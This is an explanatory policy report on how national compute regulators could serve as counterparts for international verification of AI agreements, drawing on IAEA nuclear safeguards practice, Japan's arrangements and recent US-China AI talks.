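# National compute regulators as counterparts for international verification of AI agreements

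## AI compute, international agreements and the agencies involved

A national compute regulator would be a government body that tracks the large concentrations of computer chips on which companies train and run advanced AI systems. One reason for interest in the idea is that if states agreed to limit large-scale AI development, or only to report it to one another, somebody would have to check compliance. An international inspectorate could do some of that work, but it would need an office inside each country to collect the figures, pass them on and arrange visits. Countries with a nuclear industry have had such offices for decades. For AI, governments would have to choose between creating a new civilian authority and giving the job to their export control agencies, which probably know the most about AI chips today but treat much of that knowledge as security-sensitive.

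### Compute and why it is easier to count than software

Compute means processing power. AI developers train a model by running an enormous number of small calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model slightly as they go. They use more compute to run the finished model for users. Both tasks need AI chips, which are processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs. Developers connect thousands of them into a cluster.

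The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, written FLOP. A rough estimate needs only four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that newer models have since overtaken, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their peak perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6). Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations.

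This calculation links a legal limit, stated in FLOP, to things an inspector could in principle observe. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can calculate an upper bound on the training done there without reading any code. In the example, the upper bound is about 8.6 × 10^25 operations at that precision, since no chip can run faster than its peak.

AI chips are easier to track than AI models. A finished model is a set of files, which anyone with access can copy in an afternoon without the original going missing. Ten thousand H100s cost hundreds of millions of dollars, draw up to 7 megawatts excluding cooling, and are housed in a building with a power connection. Their supply chain is also narrow. A few companies design the leading chips and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them, so there are sales records to compare with the chips installed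 in a data center.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months at a time. Rules at that scale can apply to the most advanced AI development without affecting universities, small firms or hobbyists.

Chips can still be hard to count, because a government determined to cheat could hide a data centre or spread its chips over many small sites. A chip count is also weak evidence of what the chips were used for, since the same cluster can train a new model one month and answer chatbot users the next.

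### What an agreement might ask for, and how states would check it

The lightest agreements would only require states to report information, such as the location and operator of every site above a certain number of AI chips. Stricter ones would set limits. Baker and colleagues give the examples of requiring that a model be trained with fewer than a set number of operations, or that it score below a set level on a test for a specific risk. States might also have to ensure that, before releasing a model widely, developers test how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction and deal with any unmanageable risk. Other rules could cover military uses or the sharing of benefits.

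The same paper concedes that whether such a rule makes anyone safer is a separate question. For example, developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations, so a cap on training compute that excludes dangerous models one year may allow them a few years later. The parties would therefore have to keep revising the cap.

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement follow its rules. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may refuse to hold back its own AI development if it cannot trust a rival to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it behind. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for the United States and China, and adds that a broad aim has to become a concrete claim that somebody can check. An inspector can't check "We develop AI responsibly", but can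 check "We have twelve sites with more than 10,000 AI chips, and none of them has run a training job above 10^26 operations".

A statement like that, made formally to an inspectorate, is a declaration, and verification starts with it. If a state declares those twelve sites, inspectors have to establish that the declaration is correct and complete. In the framework that Baker and colleagues set out, checking correctness means confirming that the declared models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and that the models have the properties the rules demand. Completeness has to be checked both within and beyond the declared sites. If a site has 50,000 chips and the declared work accounts for half of their running time, someone has to explain the other half, and the state may also have a thirteenth site that it did not declare. The possible tools range from devices attached to the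 chips to interviews with staff, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the technical ones.

In the last step, an inspectorate that has found a discrepancy would normally ask for an explanation, then perhaps for a visit, and would take the matter to the other parties if neither settled it. Inspectors may never catch a violation in the act, because a guilty state can stop cooperating. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties can presume a violation from the refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach.

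The national counterpart is the body that handles this work inside the inspected country. Its officials must gather figures from the companies and sign the declaration. When inspectors ask about the missing half of the running time, the officials must know the answer or have the power to get it.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The usual model for an AI inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that they stay peaceful. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, which are meant to show that no nuclear material is diverted to weapons. A national authority in each of these states keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares what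 the state holds and where. IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with what they measure on site. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, but its 35-state Board of Governors can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and report it to the United Nations Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The treaty does not require safeguards of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, which include the United States and China. These states accept them voluntarily, on civilian facilities they choose to offer.

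### Export-control agencies and the proposed compute authority

An export-control agency licenses or blocks sales of sensitive goods to other countries. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does this for most AI chips. A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS for a licence, stating the product, quantity, buyer and intended use. BIS can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it, and its agents investigate smuggling. BIS first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and because of its work since then, it probably knows more about the foreign trade in these chips than any other civilian office in Washington.

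Export licensing records omit most of the compute in the United States, the country with the largest AI companies, because a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas normally needs no export licence. They also omit the chips that China makes for itself, which may matter more with time. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they may buy under licence, as China tries to build its own industry.

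Export control and inspection also have different purposes. BIS restricts chips to keep them from rivals, while inspection would require it to be open with those same rivals. The two jobs might still help each other. Baker and colleagues observe that US controls on whole countries block harmless uses as well as military ones, and suggest that the United States could meet its security aims with less sweeping bans if it could verify how buyers use exported chips.

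A dedicated compute authority is only a proposal. It would be a civilian regulator whose main task is to oversee large concentrations of AI chips in its own country, whether or not the chips have ever crossed a border. It would most resemble the national nuclear authorities that report to the IAEA. Starting with no records and no experienced staff would be a real disadvantage, but legislators could decide at the outset what the authority may show to foreign inspectors.

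### US-China talks on AI in late 2026

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement provides for inspections of AI development. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding but does not provide for inspections. Any agreement on large-scale AI would have little effect without the United States and China, whose talks are at an early stage. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

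In late September, President Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington, and the two sides announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government issued its own statement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes from both. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange by November. The Chinese State Council used the term AI and promised the exchange in November. Neither quoted passage names the office that would run the dialogue or handle communications about incidents.

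Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The Associated Press also reported no major breakthroughs in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), though some of the experts it cited thought the working-level contacts were important.

Before the November meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for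 the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

On AI, the meeting produced a principle for armed forces. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human taking part. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither government had explained how this would work. No large news organisation appears to have reported a separate session of officials under the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November round involved anything beyond the leaders' own meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

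Nothing in this list needs an inspectorate yet. Two governments can share testing methods without inspecting each other, and counting chips would not show whether a human approved an air strike. A limit on training runs or a duty to report large clusters would be a much bigger step.

Events in the same weeks also gave some idea of how Washington divides the work. Bessent, who described the AI dialogue in public, runs the Treasury. The Commerce Department holds the licensing records on AI chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. AsiaOne also reported that Bessent played down earlier differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions.

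If these talks one day produced an agreement on compute, inspectors would ask the American and Chinese governments how many AI chips are in each data centre in their countries. Which body in each country would answer, and could it share what it knows?

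## What a national authority does under nuclear safeguards

Most of the work of a national safeguards authority is bookkeeping, backed by the legal power to make companies open their books.

### What a state agrees to do

The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Most of these states have comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all the nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium) in a state's peaceful activities. These agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Specialists call it INFCIRC/153, after its number in the IAEA's series of information circulars.

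Under the model text, every state must run a national system to account for and control its nuclear material. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state sends the IAEA an initial report of what it holds. It also describes each plant's layout and how material moves through it. It then reports changes monthly, makes sure plants keep their records for at least five years, and lets inspectors in to check.

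The agreement limits the IAEA too. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to other governments or to companies, though it may give its Board specific information that the Board needs. If a state regards a plant's design as especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can reject an individual inspector, but the Board may take up repeated refusals that hinder inspections.

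A state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. The IAEA then learns the total quantity and composition of the material but no classified details of its use. An agreement can therefore give inspectors a total without disclosing every classified detail behind it. However, inspectors cannot check the material while it is out of safeguards.

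The basic agreement gives inspectors good tools for checking what a state has declared but few for finding anything undeclared. In 1997 the IAEA's Board therefore approved a model "additional protocol", which states may also sign. A state with a protocol also declares its fuel-cycle research, its uranium mines, its makers of specialised nuclear equipment and its trade in that equipment, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). Inspectors can ask to visit such places, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, though two hours can be enough for another building on a site they are already inspecting.

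The state may ask for managed access on these visits, for instance to protect commercial secrets. It might choose the inspectors' route through a building, but it cannot use managed access to stop them from resolving the question that prompted the visit.

### The national system and the office in charge of it

People in the field often use "state system of accounting and control" to mean both the full set of laws, records and procedures and the office that oversees it. The IAEA separates the two in its 2016 guidance and calls the office the "State or regional authority with responsibility for safeguards".

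The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, lists three basic elements of the wider system: regulations, a body to implement them and an organisation to ensure that everyone complies. The regulations set out who may hold nuclear material and on what conditions, how accurately operators must measure it, how often they must count it and which records they must send in. They also specify when the government may suspend or revoke a licence.

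Who implements the regulations depends on who owns the industry. Where private companies run the plants, a government can leave the daily accounts of nuclear material to them or place an independent organisation between itself and the companies. Where the state runs the plants, it has to clearly separate the people responsible for operations from those responsible for the accounts, so that the operator doesn't check its own work.

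The organisation that ensures compliance normally belongs to the government, although Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, does the job for a group of states. These organisations differ in how much they check. At the time of the article, most checked only that operators were able to account for their material, which the IAEA called "level I assurance". Under "level II assurance", national inspectors continuously verify that the accounts and controls have worked. The IAEA's own inspectors do similar work, so the two teams have to coordinate.

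The IAEA's 2016 guidance gives the authority three functions. It regulates nuclear activities so that it always knows what material the country has, it provides the IAEA with correct and complete information on time, and it helps inspectors to verify that information and resolve any inconsistencies. A national counterpart for AI would likewise need to be able to compel operators to keep and hand over records, check those records before declaring anything, secure inspectors' access to sites, and show them its data.

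The authority also needs to be able to get other parts of government to cooperate. An education ministry may oversee the university research that a protocol covers, and an energy ministry may oversee the mines, so the IAEA wants the authority to have legally enforceable channels to both. Customs officers can also delay an inspection by holding the inspectors' equipment at the border and demanding duties that the IAEA does not have to pay.

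Governments also count nuclear material to prevent theft. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs compare this kind of accounting with its safeguards counterpart in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, and stress that the design depends heavily on who the suspect is. A security system is designed to catch a thief or a disloyal employee, so it has to detect missing grams quickly and narrow the loss down to a small area. In safeguards the suspect is the state, which would need months to turn diverted material into a weapon, and the IAEA may treat an entire site as one area. They conclude that a good domestic security system supplies most of what a state needs for safeguards, while a system built only to satisfy the IAEA usually leaves gaps in security. A government that wants to declare AI chips and prevent their theft would do well to plan for both from the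 start.

### From a plant's ledger to an inspector's query

In a hypothetical example, a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium sends a batch containing 8.1 kilograms of plutonium to another plant in the same country on 12 March.

The plant forms a "material balance area", a place for which somebody measures everything that enters and leaves. The IAEA compares the method to a bank's tracking of deposits, with an opening balance, additions and subtractions, and a closing balance. The plant's accountant enters the batch as a subtraction and records its date, identity, weight, origin and destination. Separate operating records, such as laboratory results and scale calibrations, support the figure. In this case the accountant swaps two digits and writes 1.8 kilograms.

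The plant then sends its data to the national authority, which has to check that they are correct and complete before it reports anything. The receiving plant's own entry for the same batch shows 8.1 kilograms. Nobody notices the mismatch in this case, although a careful official would.

Next, the authority puts the figures into the agreed format and sends the IAEA an inventory change report, which is due 30 days after the end of the month, on 30 April. The IAEA uses the report to update its own running inventory of the country's material. Twice a year, it sends the state a statement listing transfers for which it could not match the sender's report with the receiver's. The next statement might expose the error, but it is not due until after the summer.

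In June the plant's staff take a physical inventory, identifying and measuring everything actually there. IAEA inspectors verify the result by comparing the plant's list with its records, counting containers, weighing a random selection, taking samples for analysis and checking the calibration of the instruments. On routine inspections they may go only to points that the IAEA and the state have agreed in advance. Officials from the national authority can accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

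Now the plant can close its balance for the period:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

- MUF is the material unaccounted for.
- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period.
- X is the sum of all increases during the period, such as deliveries.
- Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments to other plants.
- PE is the physical inventory at the end of the period.

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount the plant should have according to its records. Suppose the plant began with 400 kilograms of plutonium, received 120 and shipped 150, but its books show shipments of only 143.7 because of the swapped digits. The June count finds 368.5 kilograms.

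MUF = (400 + 120 − 143.7) − 368.5 = 7.8 kilograms

The result is almost never exactly zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, since every measurement has some error and a little material stays behind in the equipment. Inspectors therefore ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their variances add up (σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error):

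σ(MUF)² = σ(PB)² + σ(X)² + σ(Y)² + σ(PE)²

With typical errors of 0.7 kilograms in each inventory and 0.3 in each flow, σ(MUF) is about 1.1 kilograms. Errors alone would rarely produce a gap of more than twice that, or 2.2 kilograms. The plant's gap is far larger, and just short of 8 kilograms, the upper figure that the IAEA gave in the 1970s for the plutonium needed to make a nuclear explosive.

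The IAEA asks the national authority about the gap, since the state has to clarify its reports on request. The authority can demand the ledgers of both plants, so it soon finds that they recorded the March shipment differently and sends in a correction. The gap shrinks to (400 + 120 − 150) − 368.5 = 1.5 kilograms, which measurement error can explain. The IAEA then sends the state its written conclusion for the area, with the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy.

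Such queries are routine. Cooley and Moran emphasise in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that a discrepancy is not a finding that the state has broken its agreement. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which may go beyond the usual places and records. Its Board can ultimately find that the IAEA is unable to verify that no diversion took place.

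Even an honest and competent authority cannot eliminate measurement error from its accounts. If the plant were ten times larger and its errors grew in proportion, the two-sigma limit would be about 22 kilograms, and somebody could take enough plutonium for a bomb without triggering an alarm. The remedies in the IAEA's article were to take inventories more often or to divide the plant into smaller areas, both of which cost money. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to back up the accounts. The problem largely disappears for fuel assemblies in a reactor, because inspectors can count them as separate, identifiable items. AI chips are more like fuel assemblies than plutonium powder in this respect.

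### Why the IAEA measures again

The model agreement requires the IAEA to make full use of the national system and avoid repeating its work unnecessarily, but also to make independent measurements and observations.

Cooley and Moran explain the second instruction by pointing out that a safeguards authority is usually part of the government, so inspectors have to assume that it would be complicit if the government diverted material. Its records may be excellent evidence of cheating by a company but are weak evidence when the state itself is dishonest. When Cooley and Moran wrote, the IAEA had not worked out how to use a national authority's records to save effort without making its own checks less effective.

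A good authority still saves inspectors time in other ways. The IAEA can share measuring equipment with it, provided the IAEA itself can authenticate and calibrate the equipment. Joint inspections with Euratom have saved money and mean fewer separate visits for the operator.

The quality of the national system also affects how often inspectors come. At a plant with more than five kilograms of plutonium, the model agreement normally caps routine inspection at 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The cap for a plant with 400 kilograms is therefore 600 person-days. When the IAEA decides how much of that time to use, it considers how promptly the state reports, how much material is unaccounted for and how independent the plant's operators are of the national accounting system. An authority that does its job well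 can therefore reduce the amount of inspection its companies face, but it cannot exempt them.

### Safety regulator, safeguards authority and contact point

Discussions of a nuclear-style regulator for AI can easily confuse safety with safeguards. A safety regulator tries to prevent accidents by setting rules for reactor design and operation and for radiation protection, but even a perfectly safe reactor could supply plutonium for a bomb. A safeguards authority checks whether all the nuclear material is where the state has declared it to be. A plant could pass that check and still have a leak.

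The diplomatic contact point has the smallest job, receiving the IAEA's letters and passing them to the right people. The IAEA wants one organisation in each state to do this, with good channels to the rest of the government. States may route the letters through their diplomatic missions in Vienna and name someone else for day-to-day contact with inspectors. A foreign ministry can therefore handle the correspondence without knowing what nuclear material any plant holds.

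States may combine these jobs or divide them. A safeguards authority can be part of a larger nuclear body that also handles safety, security, radiation protection and export and import controls. The IAEA (2021), in its guidelines for advisory missions, sees possible advantages in a single safeguards authority but accepts several bodies if each has clearly defined duties. It is stricter about independence, saying that the law and the structure of government should separate the authority from any body that promotes nuclear energy or operates nuclear plants.

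This rule does not exclude an export-control agency. Nuclear practice allows the same body to license exports and report to inspectors, and states with an additional protocol already declare some of their nuclear trade to the IAEA. The case for separating an AI compute authority from export control therefore needs an argument other than nuclear precedent. The rule would, however, count against a ministry whose main task is to help its AI companies grow, whether or not it handles exports.

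### How Japan divides the work

Japan has no nuclear weapons but has a large civilian nuclear industry, so its authority has a lot of nuclear material to account for. Two organisations do most of the safeguards work. One of them, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), licenses companies to handle nuclear material, approves their accounting rules, collects the information that Japan gives to the IAEA and carries out national inspections.

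It leaves much of the technical work to the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), which the government has designated to implement safeguards. The NMCC processes the accounting data, sends its own inspectors to the plants and analyses samples in Japan's safeguards laboratories. It then uses statistics to compare the operators' reports with the findings of its inspectors and laboratories.

If the plant with the swapped digits were in Japan, the NRA would have approved its accounting rules before the batch left. NMCC staff would check the ledger for accuracy, completeness and coherence, and should find the mistake then. The NRA would be responsible for the information sent to the IAEA, and could use its licensing power if the operator kept making such mistakes. This is much closer to what the 1970s article calls level II assurance than to level I.

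The NRA is also Japan's nuclear safety regulator, so one body does two of the three jobs. Parliament created the NRA in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, and it took over safeguards from the science and education ministry the following year. Before the NRA existed, the safety agency for power plants belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan's diplomatic mission in Vienna belongs to the foreign ministry.

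The division of work between the NRA and the NMCC would be easy to copy for AI. A compute authority could keep the legal powers and give technical work, such as counting chips and reading logs, to a specialist body. The state would still be responsible for meeting its commitments, as the IAEA holds a state to its safeguards commitments however its government divides the tasks.

### Advisory missions and weak authorities

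Since 2004 the IAEA has offered to review state systems of accounting and control (SSACs) through its Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS). By 2021 it had sent 24 missions to 23 countries. Missions take place only at a state's request and are not inspections. The state first assesses its own system. A team of about four to seven IAEA staff and outside experts then spends three to seven working days reading laws and procedures, interviewing officials and visiting plants. The state can correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot negotiate the recommendations.

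Much of the review concerns the authority's powers. Reviewers ask whether its officials may enter any nuclear plant at any time, demand documents within a reasonable period and penalise companies that break the rules. They also examine how the law protects the authority from the companies it licenses and from undue interference, and whether its budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry. The budget question would be even harder for an authority overseeing AI companies.

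The IAEA expects the authority to have set limits on material unaccounted for and on the uncertainty of that figure, and to have procedures for when a plant exceeds them. The team also looks at export and import controls, information systems, national inspections and staff training.

These missions would be the obvious source of evidence on how national authorities fail, but the IAEA restricts their reports and lets the host country decide whether to share them more widely. States that volunteer for a review may also be better run than those that do not. Public knowledge of weak authorities therefore comes mostly from general accounts.

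Cooley and Moran write that an authority may fall short because it lacks legal powers, money or technical skill, because it misunderstands its obligations, or because it does not want to cooperate. The IAEA usually responds by offering training and, where necessary, doing more of its own checks until the problem is solved. If a state is unwilling to improve, the Director General may inform the Board. Some states with an additional protocol have failed to obtain the IAEA's "broader conclusion", its stronger assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, because they did not cooperate well enough in important areas.

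An incompetent authority can make an honest state look suspicious. To the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a missing 6.3 kilograms of plutonium looks much the same whether an accountant swapped two digits or someone took the material. IAEA inspectors have to investigate either way, and they depend on the authority to help them find the cause.

Some failures are beyond the authority's control. Higher levels of government may decide which nationalities to accept as inspectors, how quickly inspectors get visas and what equipment they may bring in or take out. An inspection can therefore fail because another ministry refuses a visa, even if the authority does its accounting well.

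If a state's duties are too light, the IAEA has too little information to draw conclusions about it. Countries with very little nuclear material, for example, can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures. The IAEA tightened the standard text in 2005 so that these states must also send an initial report and admit inspectors. Some have kept the original version, and the IAEA announced in 2025 that it could no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about them, though it has no particular reason to suspect them.

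In 2020 the IAEA launched COMPASS, a training and assistance programme for states that want to improve their national safeguards authorities. The agency began a new round in 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. An AI inspectorate would probably need a similar programme, since large data centres may be built in countries where officials have no experience counting AI chips.

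## The case for a dedicated compute authority

The argument for giving this job to a new civilian regulator has four premises:

1. An international inspectorate needs one body in each country with the legal power to collect data from companies and get inspectors into buildings.
2. That body must know where the large concentrations of AI chips are.
3. It must have permission to share what it knows with the inspectorate, and be willing to do so.
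4. A civilian regulator built for oversight can share more readily than an export-control or defence agency.

The premises do not yet prove the intended conclusion, that a state joining an AI agreement should make a dedicated compute authority its national counterpart, because the last premise compares the candidates only on sharing. An export-control agency could still have better chip data or more experience investigating companies. Supporters of a new authority therefore also have to believe that a government can move data and staff into a new body more easily than it can open an old one to foreigners.

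### One body with legal powers

Treaties bind states, but most AI chips belong to companies, which answer to domestic law. If the logs from a data centre in Texas account for only half of its chips' running time, a foreign inspectorate cannot order the operator to produce the rest, so a US authority must have the power to do so. The IAEA expects national nuclear authorities to have the same power over nuclear plants.

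The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says both sides in US-China talks will need "counterpart capacity", meaning institutions that can define risk thresholds, evaluate AI systems and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. China divides responsibility for AI among at least eight official bodies, including its internet regulator, its industry ministry, the security services and the army. It has not clearly given any of them the power to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems.

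The inspectorate would also need somebody to negotiate with. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's proposed agreement on artificial superintelligence, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to settle the details of inspections with the IAEA. If an AI treaty did the same, each state would have to negotiate notice periods, the number of visits and which rooms inspectors may enter. It would want negotiators who know how a data centre works.

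A foreign ministry could serve as the contact point without a new law, and foreign ministries already deal with international organisations, including the IAEA. But a diplomat who receives a question about missing running time can only forward it to someone with the power to get an answer, so most of the case for a dedicated authority still holds.

The requirement for a single authority is harder to defend. The IAEA accepts several authorities in a country, and the Asia Society expects US-China cooperation to grow into a layered arrangement, with expert bodies discussing technical evaluation while diplomatic and national-security institutions provide political oversight. But splitting the work makes discrepancies easier to miss. Suppose an export-control agency knows that 20,000 chips arrived at a port, and an energy regulator knows that the only large data centre nearby draws enough power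 for 8,000. Neither figure looks odd alone, so someone has to see both and be answerable for the difference. A more careful premise would be that one body should be responsible for the whole declaration, however many others help prepare it.

If devices on the chips reported directly to the inspectorate, a national body would be less necessary, but somebody would still have to make the companies install them.

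### Knowing where the chips are

A national authority can declare only the sites it knows about. If it overlooked a large data centre, an honest government would appear to be cheating.

A reasonably complete register looks feasible, which is the best support for this premise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls (items with both civilian and weapons uses) has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. He thinks international rules could concentrate on the five to ten biggest AI companies. Future training runs could also be large enough for officials to notice without spy satellites. Belfield calculates that if the growth in training runs continued until 2030,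 the largest would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

Belfield admits that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, if developers learned to build equally good models with far less compute, or if they could spread training over many distant sites. In the last two cases, a register of large sites would miss more of the relevant activity, whichever agency kept it.

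The main objection is that export-control agencies already hold chip data, so a government would be paying for a second, worse database.

Export licensing records leave out most chips in American data centres, but Congress could change that. The United States has already tried to collect some of this information. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules in September 2024. The reporting threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rules took effect.

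An export-control agency could have kept the domestic register as well. Whichever body the law requires companies to report to will know where the chips are, so the need for that knowledge does not favour a new authority over BIS. If anything, it favours BIS, which could compare domestic reports with export records without asking another agency. A law could give a new authority the same advantage by requiring BIS to share its records, if secrecy rules allowed it.

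### Permission and willingness to share

An authority that knew the serial number of every AI chip in the country would still be useless to inspectors if it had to refuse their queries because the information was classified. The authority could be permitted to share this information with inspectors without making it public, since an AI inspectorate could work under confidentiality rules like the IAEA's.

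Verification can also require little data. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges (small calculations with checkable answers) to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. A legislature might find it easier to authorise sharing these results than a company's full logs, though the chips' locations could also be sensitive.

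A country's willingness to cooperate with verification depends more on its government than on its compute authority. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If this is right, each government has a reason to want the other to believe its declarations.

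Some made-up payoffs show why. Suppose a government gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races ahead while the other holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then pays better on average when

4p + 0 × (1 − p) > 3p + 2 × (1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 2/3. Two governments that would both prefer restraint can therefore end up racing because each puts the other's chance of restraint at only a half. A government in this position would want its compute authority to be as convincing as possible, since its rival will hold back only if the rival's own estimate rises above two-thirds.

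The result changes if racing ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Then no value of p is high enough, and each government does best by appearing to hold back while it races. Its compute authority would share the favorable data and withhold the rest. Inspections might still help by making secret racing riskier, but inspectors would have to rely on their own measurements. The third premise will therefore hold for some governments and not others, and the choice of agency matters mainly for those that want to be believed.

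### Why a civilian regulator

The first argument for a civilian regulator is that export control conflicts with inspection. Officials who have spent years keeping chips from rivals have good reason to guard what they know. A compute authority would start without those habits of secrecy, and its founding law could specify what foreign inspectors may see.

Setting disclosure levels early seems to matter. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend that a body testing AI models for dangerous abilities have separate levels of disclosure from its first day, ranging from unclassified ratings to classified details. They warn that national-security designations expand when nobody has defined them. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, has presumably seen this happen. They are writing about test results, but there would be similar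 pressure to classify a list of the country's largest AI data centres.

Companies might also be more candid with a body that cannot impose export controls. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The department lifted the controls after informal negotiations. A developer may therefore hesitate to send the same department detailed records of its next training run. But a civilian regulator that can withdraw licences would also have power over developers, so the difference in candour could be small.

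Defence agencies are easier to rule out. They classify much of the information they hold, and they may run large AI clusters themselves. Under nuclear practice, an operator should not keep the national accounts of material.

A civilian compute authority would not necessarily be independent, at least in the United States. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency that supervised AI would be under political control. A White House that wanted to mislead inspectors could replace the head of a compute authority as easily as the head of BIS. The civilian regulator's advantage would therefore have to come from its legal duties and routines. Even these might matter little if secrecy rules apply to the data regardless of which office holds it.

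### Belfield's domestic regimes

Belfield's plan comes closest to the full argument. He would have each country regulate the largest training runs, with 10^26 operations as the initial threshold, and he builds up the regulator's powers in stages:

- Companies would notify the government before a large training run. Regulators might later require a risk assessment, and eventually approve such runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches.
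- Companies would report how they protect their training systems and finished models from theft. The standards would rise over time.
- Data-centre operators would report large sites and large foreign cloud-computing jobs. Auditors would later receive continuous, anonymised usage reports, and regulators could inspect the sites to see whether anyone had tampered with the chips and whether the reports were accurate.
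- Companies would share the results of safety tests, and regulators could eventually decide whether to allow a model's release.

A government could bar a company that broke the rules from accumulating large numbers of chips. A regulator with all of these powers would know where the compute was and could enter the sites that housed it. Belfield expects its inspections to also help enforce export controls, by showing that nobody had smuggled the chips abroad. So his regulator would do some of the export-control work that the fourth premise treats as a reason for caution.

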